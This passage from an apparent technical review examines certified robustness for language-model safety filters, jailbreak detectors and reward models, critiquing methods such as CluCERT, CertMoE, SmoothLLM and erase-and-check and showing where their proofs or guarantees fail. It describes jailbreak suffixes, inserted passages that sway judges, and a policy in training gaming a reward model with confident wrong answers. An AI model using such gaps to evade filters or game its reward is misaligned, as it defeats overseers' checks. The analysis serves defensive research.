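Chen and colleagues attribute the limit on the guarantee to noise that ignores content, which they say is more likely to remove information the detector needs when requests are longer. Their formula suggests a somewhat different reason. A prompt repeated five times has about 15 critical tokens, and 25% noise changes all of them in fewer than one in a billion copies. The attacker's edits set the tighter limit. Noise hides all seven edits in 0.25⁷ of the copies, or about six in 100,000, which is just above the threshold. With eight edits, the fraction falls below the threshold, however long the prompt is.

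More noise would hide more edits. At 50% noise, the formula allows a radius of up to 13 for a typical prompt repeated five times, but the detector would have to flag 99.992% of copies with half their tokens missing. Chen and colleagues tested repeated prompts only at 10% and 25%. On single requests, raising the noise from 10% to 50% cut the mean radius for blanks from 1.82 to 0.94, because the noise removed critical words too often.

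Noise that ignores content uses a single rate for every word, and that rate has to both hide the attacker's edits and preserve the text's meaning. Noise that spared the important words could do better, but the attacker can change which words are important, and the proof would then have to compare copies made at different noise rates. Chen and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

For blanks or random tokens, the bound is already tight given only p, so a better calculation from the same measurements can't improve it. Methods could improve it by using more information about the detector, such as its flagged share on several related texts or a limit on how fast its output can change. Assuming the detector answers only yes or no could also tighten the bound, but the exact calculation can grow exponentially, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

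### Does a certificate for filtered text cover the original?

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies GPT-3.5 through its public interface, with mean radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film-review sentences, 3.51 words for AG-News topics, and 1.16 words for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Masking alone, with the text prepared the same way, gives 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 words.

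The method first uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and selects a fixed number of them, L. It then makes 1,000 copies of the text, each with random words among those L replaced by synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. GPT-3.5 classifies the copies in that group, and the certificate is based on these votes.

The radius applies to the filtered text, but an attacker edits the original. For example, a filter might reduce "a slow start but superb acting and music" to its four most important words, "slow start superb acting". If an attacker changes "music" to "boredom", the filter might rank "boredom" among the top four and drop "slow", which leaves "start superb acting boredom". All four positions have changed, so even a radius of three on the filtered text would not cover this single edit.

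To extend a certificate from the filtered text to the original, a developer needs a number c such that one edit to the original changes at most c positions in the filtered text. The certified radius for the original is then the radius for the filtered text divided by c, rounded down. When a language model does the ranking, there is no obvious c smaller than L.

Some filters preserve the guarantee. If a filter removes every word on a fixed list, one substitution in the original text becomes at most one insertion, deletion or substitution in the filtered text. A certificate from random deletion covers all three, so the same radius holds for substitutions in the original. Another solution is to add the noise first and filter each noisy copy. The filter then becomes part of the evaluator, like Chen and colleagues' repair model, and the certificate applies to the original text. This requires one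 filter call per copy.

*CluCERT* has two other weak points. First, its proof assumes that two copies are identical whenever the program has replaced all the words on which the original texts differ. This is true of blanks, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so "good" may become "fine" while "bad" becomes "poor". SAFER accounts for this through the overlap between synonym sets, but the *CluCERT* bound does not. Second, the bound describes shares among all copies, while the vote uses only the largest group, and an edit can change which group is largest. *CluCERT* shows that its formula returns a larger radius when grouping strengthens the leading verdict, but not that the formula still holds for the copies that remain after grouping. The reported radii are probably better read as measures of stability than as certificates.

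### Certificates that attacks can break

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, attacked three such models within radii that earlier smoothing methods had certified. They used 100 texts per dataset and counted a certificate as broken if any of three standard attacks changed the smoothed verdict. These are the results for film-review sentences, with masking as the earlier method:

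| Model | Certified by masking | Of these, broken | Certified with CertMoE added | Of these, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94% | 33.0% | 64% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39.3% | 44% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36.2% | 38% | 0% |

The confidence level was 90%, so about one certificate in ten could be invalid by chance, but not a third or more. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to the router, because an edit can change which experts process a text. Their method first tries to certify that the chosen experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies the model restricted to that pool. The final radius is the smaller of the two results. They report the share of texts with a radius of at least one but no mean radius. The procedure takes about twice as long as masking alone.

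A constant in the formula is a more likely cause than routing. It reduces the estimated effect of an edit, and it should be an upper bound on how often a verdict can occur among copies that show a changed word, including copies of the attacked text. Wang and colleagues estimate it by sampling, but nobody has the attacked text at that stage, so the only safe value is 1. Routing is an unconvincing explanation because the smoothing proof works for any function of the text, including one with a router that chooses experts from the text.

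At the paper's stated masking rate of 20%, setting the constant to 1 would leave almost nothing to certify. A changed word stays visible in about 80% of copies, so one edit could overturn even a unanimous vote. The high certified shares for masking therefore seem to come from the estimated constant, unless the program used a different masking rate from the one stated.

The share of certificates that the attacks broke also depended on the size of the expert pool. For Qwen, they broke 6.25% with a pool of 20% of the experts and 44.93% with a pool of 40%. The theorem allows either size, so a valid method should have kept the rate near or below 10% in both cases. Wang and colleagues chose the pool size on separate validation texts, which is reasonable for an empirical test of stability but cannot fix the proof.

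### Reported radii of about 15 tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from only some of their tokens. At test time, the system hides a random part of the request 100,000 times, leaving the surrounding template intact. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report a mean radius of 14.6 tokens under one standard attack and 15.2 under another. Computing all the certificates took about 450 GPU-hours.

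Their theorem does not match its proof. Let ρ be the probability that all r changed tokens are hidden in a copy, and let the margin be the leading verdict's share of the votes minus the other verdict's share. By the same reasoning as in *CERT-ED*, the margin must exceed 2(1 − ρ), and the proof reaches this condition. The theorem and the algorithm instead require only a margin above 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by 1, the largest value a margin can take.

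With 70% of tokens visible, noise hides a single changed token 30% of the time. The theorem requires a margin above 0.4, but its proof requires one above 1.4, so not even one edit can be certified. The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius that the proof's condition allows for any text. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, indicate how useful the model remains.

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
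|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

Even the theorem's weaker condition cannot produce the headline result. At 70% visibility and the stated 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies would give a radius of at most seven, which is below the reported median and far below the reported means.

The training method may still be useful because it teaches a model to give reliable verdicts on incomplete text, which every smoothing certificate depends on. With a threshold as low as Chen and colleagues', the same noise could certify up to seven tokens if false alarms stayed rare enough.

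### A defence probability instead of a radius

SmoothLLM protects a model that answers requests. It changes random characters in a prompt, collects a response to each altered copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and found that attack success declines gradually instead of dropping to zero.

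They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes an attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For one type of attack on Llama-2, they fit the success rate after k changes as

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% at k = 6. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a prompt has 240 characters, the attacker wrote 100 of them, and the defence changes 24 at random. On average, ten of the changes land in the attacker's text. This number follows a hypergeometric distribution, which gives a lower bound on the chance that one altered copy is harmless. A binomial formula then gives the chance that most copies are harmless. They conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95% probability of a successful defence.

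This result has no certified radius. The 95% is a forecast for attacks that behave like those in the fitted data, and it assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Their second type of attack, which rephrases requests in ordinary language, needs a larger k for the same ε. An attack that tolerates character changes would break the assumption altogether. The vote also relies on a classifier to recognize harmful responses, and the certificate takes its labels as given. Chen and colleagues' certificates for the same noise cover only 2.25 to 3.84 character substitutions on average, but they hold for any attacker who stays within that limit.

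### The cost of certifying a training run

Suppose a developer wants to certify the scores of a million responses, with 5,000 calls each as in *CERT-ED*. That takes five billion calls to the reward model. A 72-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1.44 × 10¹¹ operations per token. On processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, responses of 1,000 tokens would require:

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens per call | Processor-hours |
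|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary score per response | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5,000 copies, 90% of tokens deleted | 5 billion | 100 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 copies, tokens masked | 5 billion | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 million copies, tokens masked | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 100 million |

The estimate leaves out the prompt, which the system can process once and reuse for every copy of a response. Cheng and colleagues do this with the fixed parts of their input. Using an 8-billion-parameter evaluator would divide each figure by nine.

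Better sampling could reduce computation much more. With 90% deletion and a majority vote, a radius of six requires a lower bound of 96.9% on the leading verdict's share. If the evaluator gives the same verdict on every copy, 94 copies are enough to establish that bound at 95% confidence. A program could therefore certify the easy cases after about 100 calls and continue sampling only for the others, which would reduce the number of calls by a factor of up to 50. Its stopping rule would have to be fixed in advance, because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false certificate.

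The number of copies needed grows fairly slowly as the required confidence rises. To be 95% confident that all million certificates are valid, the developer can allow each one an error probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. A unanimous verdict then requires 527 copies instead of 94.

*CluCERT* reports a speedup of 6.8 times, which comes mainly from using a synonym list in place of a language model that fills in hidden words. Plain masking and deletion don't use such a model, so they would gain little from this change. Faster sampling also leaves the largest possible radius unchanged.

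Reward scores may not need individual certificates. The limit on how far r edits can move a smoothed score is the same for every text, so the developer only has to estimate that score accurately. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 copies to get within 0.05 of the true average at 95% confidence. Scoring a single random copy of each response takes less compute. Its expected score is exactly the smoothed score, so the limit still holds on average over the noise. However, individual rewards would be much noisier, and dividing them by the standard deviation of a small group, as *Nemotron-Cascade* does, would not preserve that average exactly.

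## What does checking every shortened version of a text guarantee?

Random deletion gives small radii because the verdict depends on an average over all the shortened copies of a text, and an edited text shares few of those copies with the original. If one flagged copy were enough to flag the whole text, the two texts would need to share only that one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to detect harmful prompts. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

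The attacker in this threat model adds tokens to a harmful prompt to hide it from the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the context changed some of their verdicts.

### The proof

Let F be the filter, P a harmful prompt that F flags, and P′ the same prompt with at most d tokens added.

1. Deleting the added tokens from P′ gives back P, and the procedure tries this deletion because it covers at most d tokens.
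2. F flags P.
3. One flag is enough, so the procedure flags P′.

For example, let P be "How do I cause a poisoning?" and let the attacker add "thanks very much" at the end. With d = 5, the procedure creates five shortened versions by deleting one to five words from the end, and the third version is P itself.

The proof works for any filter, however large, and needs no sampling. If the filter's answers are partly random, the procedure flags P′ with at least the probability that the filter flags P. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered ones, whatever the value of d. There is no guarantee for harmful texts that the filter misses even when they are unaltered, like the toxic ones that Kezins and colleagues' classifiers missed.

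Relying on a single flag certifies suffixes of up to d tokens. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify at most d/2 tokens, so ten instead of twenty when d is 20. Chen and colleagues use a milder form of the single-flag rule by setting a very low threshold for their smoothed detectors.

The guarantee is based on the filter's verdict on P. The procedure's own verdict isn't stable in the same way, because if it flags a text only due to a version with the maximum d tokens deleted, adding one more token can remove the flag.

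### The number of checks

The number of shortened versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the attacker adds 30, so the evaluator receives n = 530 tokens and has to allow for d = 30 deletions.

| Where the tokens may be | Number of checks | For n = 530, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 31 |
| In one block anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 15,466 |
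| In k blocks | grows roughly as (nd)^k | about 57 million for two blocks with 30 tokens in total |
| Scattered anywhere | sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, i) for i = 0 to d | about 9 × 10⁴⁸ |

Checking every version with a suffix removed takes little compute. Each version is an opening portion of the same text, so a filter that reads from left to right can score all 31 in roughly one pass. Removing a single block from anywhere in the text takes much more compute but is possible. It needs about three times as many calls as scoring the 5,000 copies in *CERT-ED*, and the filter reads about thirty times as much text, because those copies keep only a tenth of their words. Checking every version with scattered tokens removed is infeasible at this length.

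Pisano and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, criticize the method for requiring exponential computation, but that is true only when the added tokens are scattered through the text. They also say the model being defended has to run repeatedly, but only the filter does, and it can be much smaller. Their objection that the guarantee covers only additions up to a fixed size is correct in every case.

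More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If errors were independent, the filter could make at most one error in about 1.5 million checks for 99% of harmless 530-token answers to pass all 15,466 checks. Errors on overlapping versions of a text tend to occur together, so the filter can make errors more often than that and still reach 99%, but a filter that is accurate on whole texts may still not be accurate enough.

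### Results on short prompts

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, and another by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, and the DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 in its test set. These rates are also the certified accuracies. When erase-and-check deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, it passed 97% of safe prompts using the Llama 2 filter and 98% using the DistilBERT filter.

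For the harder kinds of attack, these are the results with DistilBERT:

| Where the tokens may be | Most tokens deleted | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Going from 10 to 30 deletions barely changes the time because the safe prompts average only about 14 tokens, so the procedure usually runs out of text to delete. It is therefore hard to estimate from these results how often a 500-token answer would pass. The test set is also small, and the 98.3% figure reflects two false alarms in 120 prompts. Llama 2 performed less well with the extra checks. Kumar and colleagues deleted at most 12 tokens in a single block and at most three scattered tokens.

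A faster variant checks only a random 30% of the versions with tokens deleted from the end. It caught over 90% of prompts altered by a standard attack, in under 0.03 seconds each, but it has no certificate because it may skip the version with exactly the attack's tokens removed.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) independently tested erase-and-check in *JailbreakBench*, combining it with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They found it the most solid of three defences, though between 0% and 25% of attacks still succeeded. They reused attacks made for undefended models, so attacks designed for this defence might succeed more often. Refusals of harmless requests did not rise substantially.

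The certificate also depends on the attacker leaving the original prompt intact. If the attacker replaces a word in P, the first line of the proof no longer holds, because deleting words cannot restore the original one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports a test of 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, in which deleting more tokens did not change how many succeeded. The paper attributes this to the harmful meaning being spread throughout each prompt, so that no shortened version was a plain harmful request the filter could recognize.

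### When shortening makes a text look harmful

A harmless prompt passes only if the filter accepts every shortened version of it. For this to work without false alarms, harmless texts have to stay harmless when shortened:

if x is harmless and x⁻ is a permitted shortening of x, then x⁻ is harmless.

Kumar and colleagues designed both filters with this in mind. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short and incomplete, and they added shortened safe prompts, labelled as safe, to DistilBERT's training data. They generated the safe prompts with ChatGPT, and the examples they give easily meet the condition. For instance, no shortened version of "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" is a harmful request.

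Many ordinary prompts don't meet it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 25 of these are safe only because of a stated context. "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" and "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" become different questions without the mention of the game. A filter trained on shortened versions of such prompts, all labelled safe, would learn to accept requests it should flag.

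A better filter can't solve this. As with the two earlier questions about poisoning, a detector that flags "How can I build a weapon?" and is certified against two-word suffixes must also flag the Minecraft question. The guarantee covers any added text of that length, including context that makes the request harmless.

Research on malware detection has reached the same conclusion in a more general form. An attacker can easily add code to a malicious program but can't easily remove the parts that do the damage. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no permitted change can turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign". They prove that a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature increases, is robust if the attacker can only increase features, so it resists any number of additions. They also prove that every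 robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by transforming its features.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotone detector for Android apps. It turns each feature of an app, such as a permission the app requests, into a list of numbers. It then keeps the largest value in each position across features and adds these values using non-negative weights to get a score, so adding features never lowers the score. None of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded the detector.

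They describe the drawback as ignoring all evidence that an app is harmless. An earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate this way. Herzog and colleagues largely avoided the loss, which suggests that malicious apps usually contain enough incriminating features to be detected from those alone. Prompts like the Minecraft question are harder because a monotone detector has to ignore the only sign that they are safe.

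### Taking the lowest score of a shortened answer

A grader faces an attacker who adds text to raise a score, so the equivalent procedure takes the lowest score over all shortened versions of an answer. If R(x, y) is the ordinary score of answer y to prompt x, and y′ is y with at most d tokens added, then

lowest score over shortened versions of y′ ≤ R(x, y).

The same proof works here because y is one of the shortened versions of y′. The guarantee is one-sided, meaning that additions can't raise an answer above its original score. It doesn't require a fixed score range or an estimate of true quality. None of the papers discussed here applies erase-and-check to grading.

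The difficulty is that a good answer usually gets worse when part of it is missing. Take this proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

1. Write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers.
2. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1).
3. This is twice a whole number, so it is even.

Suppose a grader gives a three-line proof 10 points, and the procedure may delete any one line. The score drops to 6 without line 1, to 3 without line 2, and to 8 without line 3.

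| Answer | Ordinary score | Lowest score with at most one line deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 10 | 3 |
| Proof without line 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Proof without line 2, plus an empty sentence that impresses the grader | 8 | 3 |

The procedure cancels the effect of the empty sentence, but it also gives the complete proof the same score as the padded one. Both are the incomplete proof plus one line, so the guarantee limits both to 3 points. Any other grader with this guarantee would have the same limit, because it would have to treat the missing step and the empty sentence alike.

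Graders of proofs are supposed to notice missing steps. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs the grader to penalize skipped steps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs, instructs its judges to mark a proof incorrect if it leaves out algebra-heavy computations. Deletions are an even bigger problem for short answers, since removing two characters from "5/2" leaves "5", which is a different answer.

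Using the lowest score as a training reward would also encourage repetition. A proof that states every line twice still contains every line after one is removed, so a policy could gain seven points in the example by repeating itself.

### Tasks that look for one bad thing

The method suits evaluations that check whether a text contains something that later additions can't cancel. For example, a judge might read the transcript of an AI agent's work to check whether the agent deleted an audit log. If it did, nothing the agent does afterward changes that. The judge can take the highest violation score over all shortened versions of the transcript. A transcript with no violation still scores low as long as none of its shortened versions looks like a violation.

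Transcripts also divide into units like messages and commands, so the procedure can delete whole actions instead of tokens. For a transcript of 200 actions, allowing for one added block of up to 20 actions takes 3,811 checks. If a single action is enough to prove the violation, the judge can score each action separately, which takes only 200 checks and covers any number of added actions. If proving the violation takes two actions together, the judge must also check every pair, which adds 19,900 checks.

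Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation similarly recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning each one for attacks, because the classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time. This doesn't provide a certificate, because added text can change where the segments begin and end. Using whole actions as the units avoids this problem if the software that records the transcript sets their boundaries.

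Deleting a log may be fine if the operator asked for it, but a shortened transcript that omits the request would make the deletion look like a violation to the judge. Every shortened version should therefore keep the operator's instructions and cut only from the part the agent controls.

The same approach could detect leaked personal data, copied passages or calls to a forbidden function in code. It could also work for some rubric criteria, such as one that penalizes a medical answer for recommending a dangerous drug, but not for those that depend on the whole answer, such as one that rewards a sound explanation. Even where the approach fits, deleting single words is risky, because removing "do not" from "do not take penicillin" turns a warning into a recommendation. Deleting whole sentences avoids this error, but the guarantee then covers only attackers who add whole sentences.

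## What does an edit bound say when the attacker writes the whole text?

Every certificate described so far limits how far an attacker can move from a given text. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it only slightly. Spammers, however, write their messages from scratch, as do many of the people and models that try to influence an evaluator.

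### Who writes the text

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attacker. Two start from an example they did not choose; one must keep it indistinguishable from the original, and the other must keep its content recognizably the same. Of the other three, one can submit anything that looks genuine, one can submit anything that carries required content, such as an advertisement, and one can submit anything at all. They looked for a real system whose attackers had to keep the changed example indistinguishable from the original, but found no convincing case.

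| Attacker | Starting text | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Certification papers | a text from a test set | number of edits |
| Author who adds a passage | an honest document | often only the evaluator's maximum input length |
| Policy in training | none, only a prompt | maximum length of a response |
| Someone who searches many candidates | any number of finished texts | number of attempts |

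A policy in training writes its whole response to a prompt, up to 12,000 tokens in *Nemotron-Cascade*, so there is no honest original to count edits from. A developer could pick a stand-in, such as the response the policy would have given before training, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ by many edits. If two 500-word answers share only 200 words in the same order, at least 300 edits separate them, whereas the largest mean radius that AdaptDel+ reached on any of its four text datasets was 12.35 words.

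An author who adds a passage does start from an original, but the passage can be any length. Al Masoud and colleagues' survey includes work in which text inserted into the evaluated material led judges to select an answer the attacker had chosen.

An attacker who can search many candidate texts doesn't need to edit any of them. Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest version the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary examples and hopes that the model misjudges one. Every model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable to this, and a defence that raises the error rate makes the attack easier. On film reviews, the smoothed CERT-ED classifier misjudges 11.7% of unaltered texts, compared with 6.5% for the same kind of model without smoothing. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 8.5 to find a mistake by the smoothed model and 15.3 for the unsmoothed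 one. A misjudged review can also have a certified radius, so the certificates don't prevent this attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point in a subsection of his own. He argued that how often a model makes errors on a test set matters less for security than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. On that view, a certificate is worth some extra errors because it removes the ones right next to a known text. The argument is weaker when the attacker is a policy in training, which produces many thousands of responses and learns from the score of each one.

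### Thirty inserted tokens

The mismatch is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an evaluator gives the right verdict on 99% of the shortened copies of a 500-token answer, and a majority vote decides. An attacker then inserts 30 tokens, about two sentences. By the formula in *RS-Del*, the verdict is safe against r edits of any kind if the deletion rate b satisfies

b^r ≥ 1 + 0.5 − 0.99 = 0.51.

For r = 30 this gives b = 0.51^(1/30), or about 97.8%. The evaluator therefore has to reach its verdict from about 11 of the 500 tokens. A certificate that covers only insertions would need almost the same rate, 97.7%.

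| Edits to withstand | Deletion rate needed | Average number of tokens left out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 245 |
| 6 | 89.4% | 53 |
| 30 | 97.8% | 11 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.7 |

Beyond the first few edits, the number of tokens left is roughly 0.67 times the length of the text divided by the number of edits. Longer texts therefore help only if the attacker's passage doesn't grow with them. If the passage is one tenth as long as the answer, withstanding it leaves about seven tokens, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 50,000.

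A classifier can do some tasks well from about 11 words of a text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested AdaptDel with settings that keep about that many words of an average email, and it correctly classified 97.69% of emails as spam or not. Its accuracy was 85.25% on film reviews cut to the same length. For ratings on a five-star scale, accuracy was 48.40% with about six words, compared with 69.25% with the full text. A judge that has to follow an argument or check a proof would presumably do much worse, because any 11 words of a proof leave out nearly all its steps.

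In the last row of the table, 51% of the copies contain no tokens. The evaluator gives all of these empty copies the same verdict, so that verdict wins the majority vote for every text of up to 500 tokens. A better method could not avoid this, because any two texts of at most 500 tokens are within 500 edits of each other, and a certificate of radius 500 for one of them guarantees the same verdict for all of them. An evaluator with a certificate large enough to cover an attacker who writes the whole text would have to give the same verdict to every text the attacker could write.

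The calculation for 30 tokens depends on the majority vote. A guardrail that flags a text when only 1% of its copies look harmful can withstand 30 insertions at a deletion rate of 85.8%, which leaves about 71 of 500 tokens. Such a low threshold causes more false alarms, as do the very low thresholds that Chen and colleagues used for their detectors.

An evaluator may also resist attacks beyond its certified radius, though without proof. *RS-Del* tested its smoothed malware detector against six published attacks with no limit on edits, and four of the attacks produced files well outside the certified radius. Of the six attacks, four succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the ordinary one.

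### Certificates for the text that arrives

Researchers compute certificates for test texts that they know to be unaltered. A deployed evaluator receives a text z and doesn't know its history. It can still compute a certificate for z, and edit distance is the same in both directions, so a certified radius of r at z means that

if an honest original x lies within r edits of z, then f(x) = f(z).

The guarantee doesn't require knowing the original text x or whether anyone changed it. If an attacker made at most r edits, those edits did not change the verdict.

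This reading gives a larger bound when the attacker can only insert. The original is then the received text with some words missing, so a certificate against deletions is enough. In the earlier example with 90% deletion and 99% agreement, that certificate covered 37 words instead of six. An essay that passes this way would also have passed with any 37 of its words removed. For example, inserting 30 tokens can lift an essay that fails on every copy to a pass on at most 95.8% of them, which is enough to win a majority vote but not to meet a 99% requirement. Honest essays have to meet the same requirement with nine tenths of their words missing, and many good ones probably would not.

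When a policy writes the whole response, there is no honest original within r edits, so the guarantee is still true but offers no protection. Suppose a policy has learned to write confident, well-organized answers with wrong conclusions, and the reward model gives them high scores. Changing any six words would leave such an answer as confident and wrong as before. A certificate would then prove that the mistaken high score is stable under small edits.

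Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point about certified robustness in general. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different verdict. Manipulated inputs can also have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the input. Certified accuracy avoids the problem by counting only correct verdicts, but this requires the true label of each text, which a deployed system does not have.

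Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a developer can act on is the absence of a certificate. They accept that manipulated inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because such inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, but no theory guarantees this. Their conclusion seems too strong when something else limits the attacker. A developer who knows that nobody could have changed more than six words learns something useful from a radius of six. But the developer has to know that limit from the situation, because the certificate doesn't provide it.

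*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that try to certify each input and abstain when certification fails. If an evaluator answers only when the certified radius is at least r, two texts with opposite answers must be more than 2r edits apart. Otherwise, some text halfway between them would lie within r edits of both, and the two certificates would guarantee it opposite verdicts. With r = 6, an attacker who starts from a certified fail needs at least 13 edits to reach a certified pass, but an attacker who writes the whole text doesn't have to start from a fail.

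### Why small steps do not add up

A long series of small edits is safe if every text along the way has a certificate. But a series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so if every text had a certified radius of at least one, all texts would get the same verdict. An evaluator that gives two different verdicts must therefore have some texts with a radius of zero.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this for scores. If a sequence of texts starts with a score below a threshold τ and ends with a score at or above it, then somewhere in the sequence a text scores below τ and the next scores at or above it, so the verdict changes in a single step. Certificates at the two ends of the sequence show that this step isn't close to either end, but they cannot rule it out.

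The bound on how much a smoothed score can change weakens similarly as the number of edits grows. With 90% deletion and scores between 0 and 1, it rises from 0.10 for one edit to 0.99 for 44. For two answers that differ in 300 words, the bound is still valid but allows almost any two scores.

Training gives a policy no incentive to make only small changes to its text. Its parameters change gradually, but it writes each response from scratch instead of editing an earlier one. How training on an imperfect reward affects the policy is a separate problem that an edit bound doesn't address.

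### The Defense Trilemma

The main result of Bhatt and colleagues' paper concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before a language model reads it. Let f(x) measure how badly the model behaves on prompt x, with scores below τ counting as safe, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. The trilemma is between these properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | nearby prompts get nearby rewrites, with no jumps |
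| Preserved utility | D(x) = x for every safe prompt |
| Completeness | f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt |

The theorem assumes that f is continuous and that the prompts form a connected space, meaning one piece without gaps. If that space contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no wrapper can have all three properties.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let τ be 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are safe. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But f(0.5) = 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof follows the same reasoning, and Bhatt and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

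The theorem guarantees only a small failure, which may be a single prompt that scores exactly τ. If the model's behaviour at that level is a polite refusal, nobody is harmed. Under stronger assumptions, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if bad behaviour increases faster near that prompt than the wrapper can reduce it. If the utility condition is relaxed so that the wrapper may change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, some prompt at the threshold still scores at least τ − ε after rewriting.

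Text does not satisfy the connectedness assumption when distance is counted in edits, because any two different texts are at least one edit apart. One of the paper's counterexamples has just two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and a wrapper that maps both to the safe prompt has all three properties.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that preserves utility and makes every prompt safe must return the same output for at least two different prompts. If u is unsafe and D(u) is safe, then D leaves D(u) unchanged, so u and D(u) end up as the same prompt. This result is much milder. A wrapper that replaced every unsafe prompt with "Hello" would meet both conditions. It would lose only the information about which unsafe prompt had arrived, and another program could log that beforehand.

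They connect the two versions by noting that any finite set of observed scores extends to a continuous function, and that the main theorem applies to every such extension. That is correct, but the prompt at the threshold may then lie between actual texts, so nobody can type it.

Their experiments are consistent with the theory but add little to it. They sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority, and filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe. The main test used a wrapper that changes nothing, so the unsafe cells stayed unsafe by definition. For a smooth wrapper that did move the prompts, the theory predicted that three particular cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Wrappers that were allowed to jump did better the farther they could move a prompt, and one that could move it up to eight cells left none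 unsafe.

How much of this applies to evaluators depends on their type. A guardrail classifier that blocks a prompt doesn't rewrite it, and Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that reject inputs, along with output filters, ensembles, human review and changes to the model's training. A reward model or judge returns a score rather than a new text, so on its own it isn't a wrapper.

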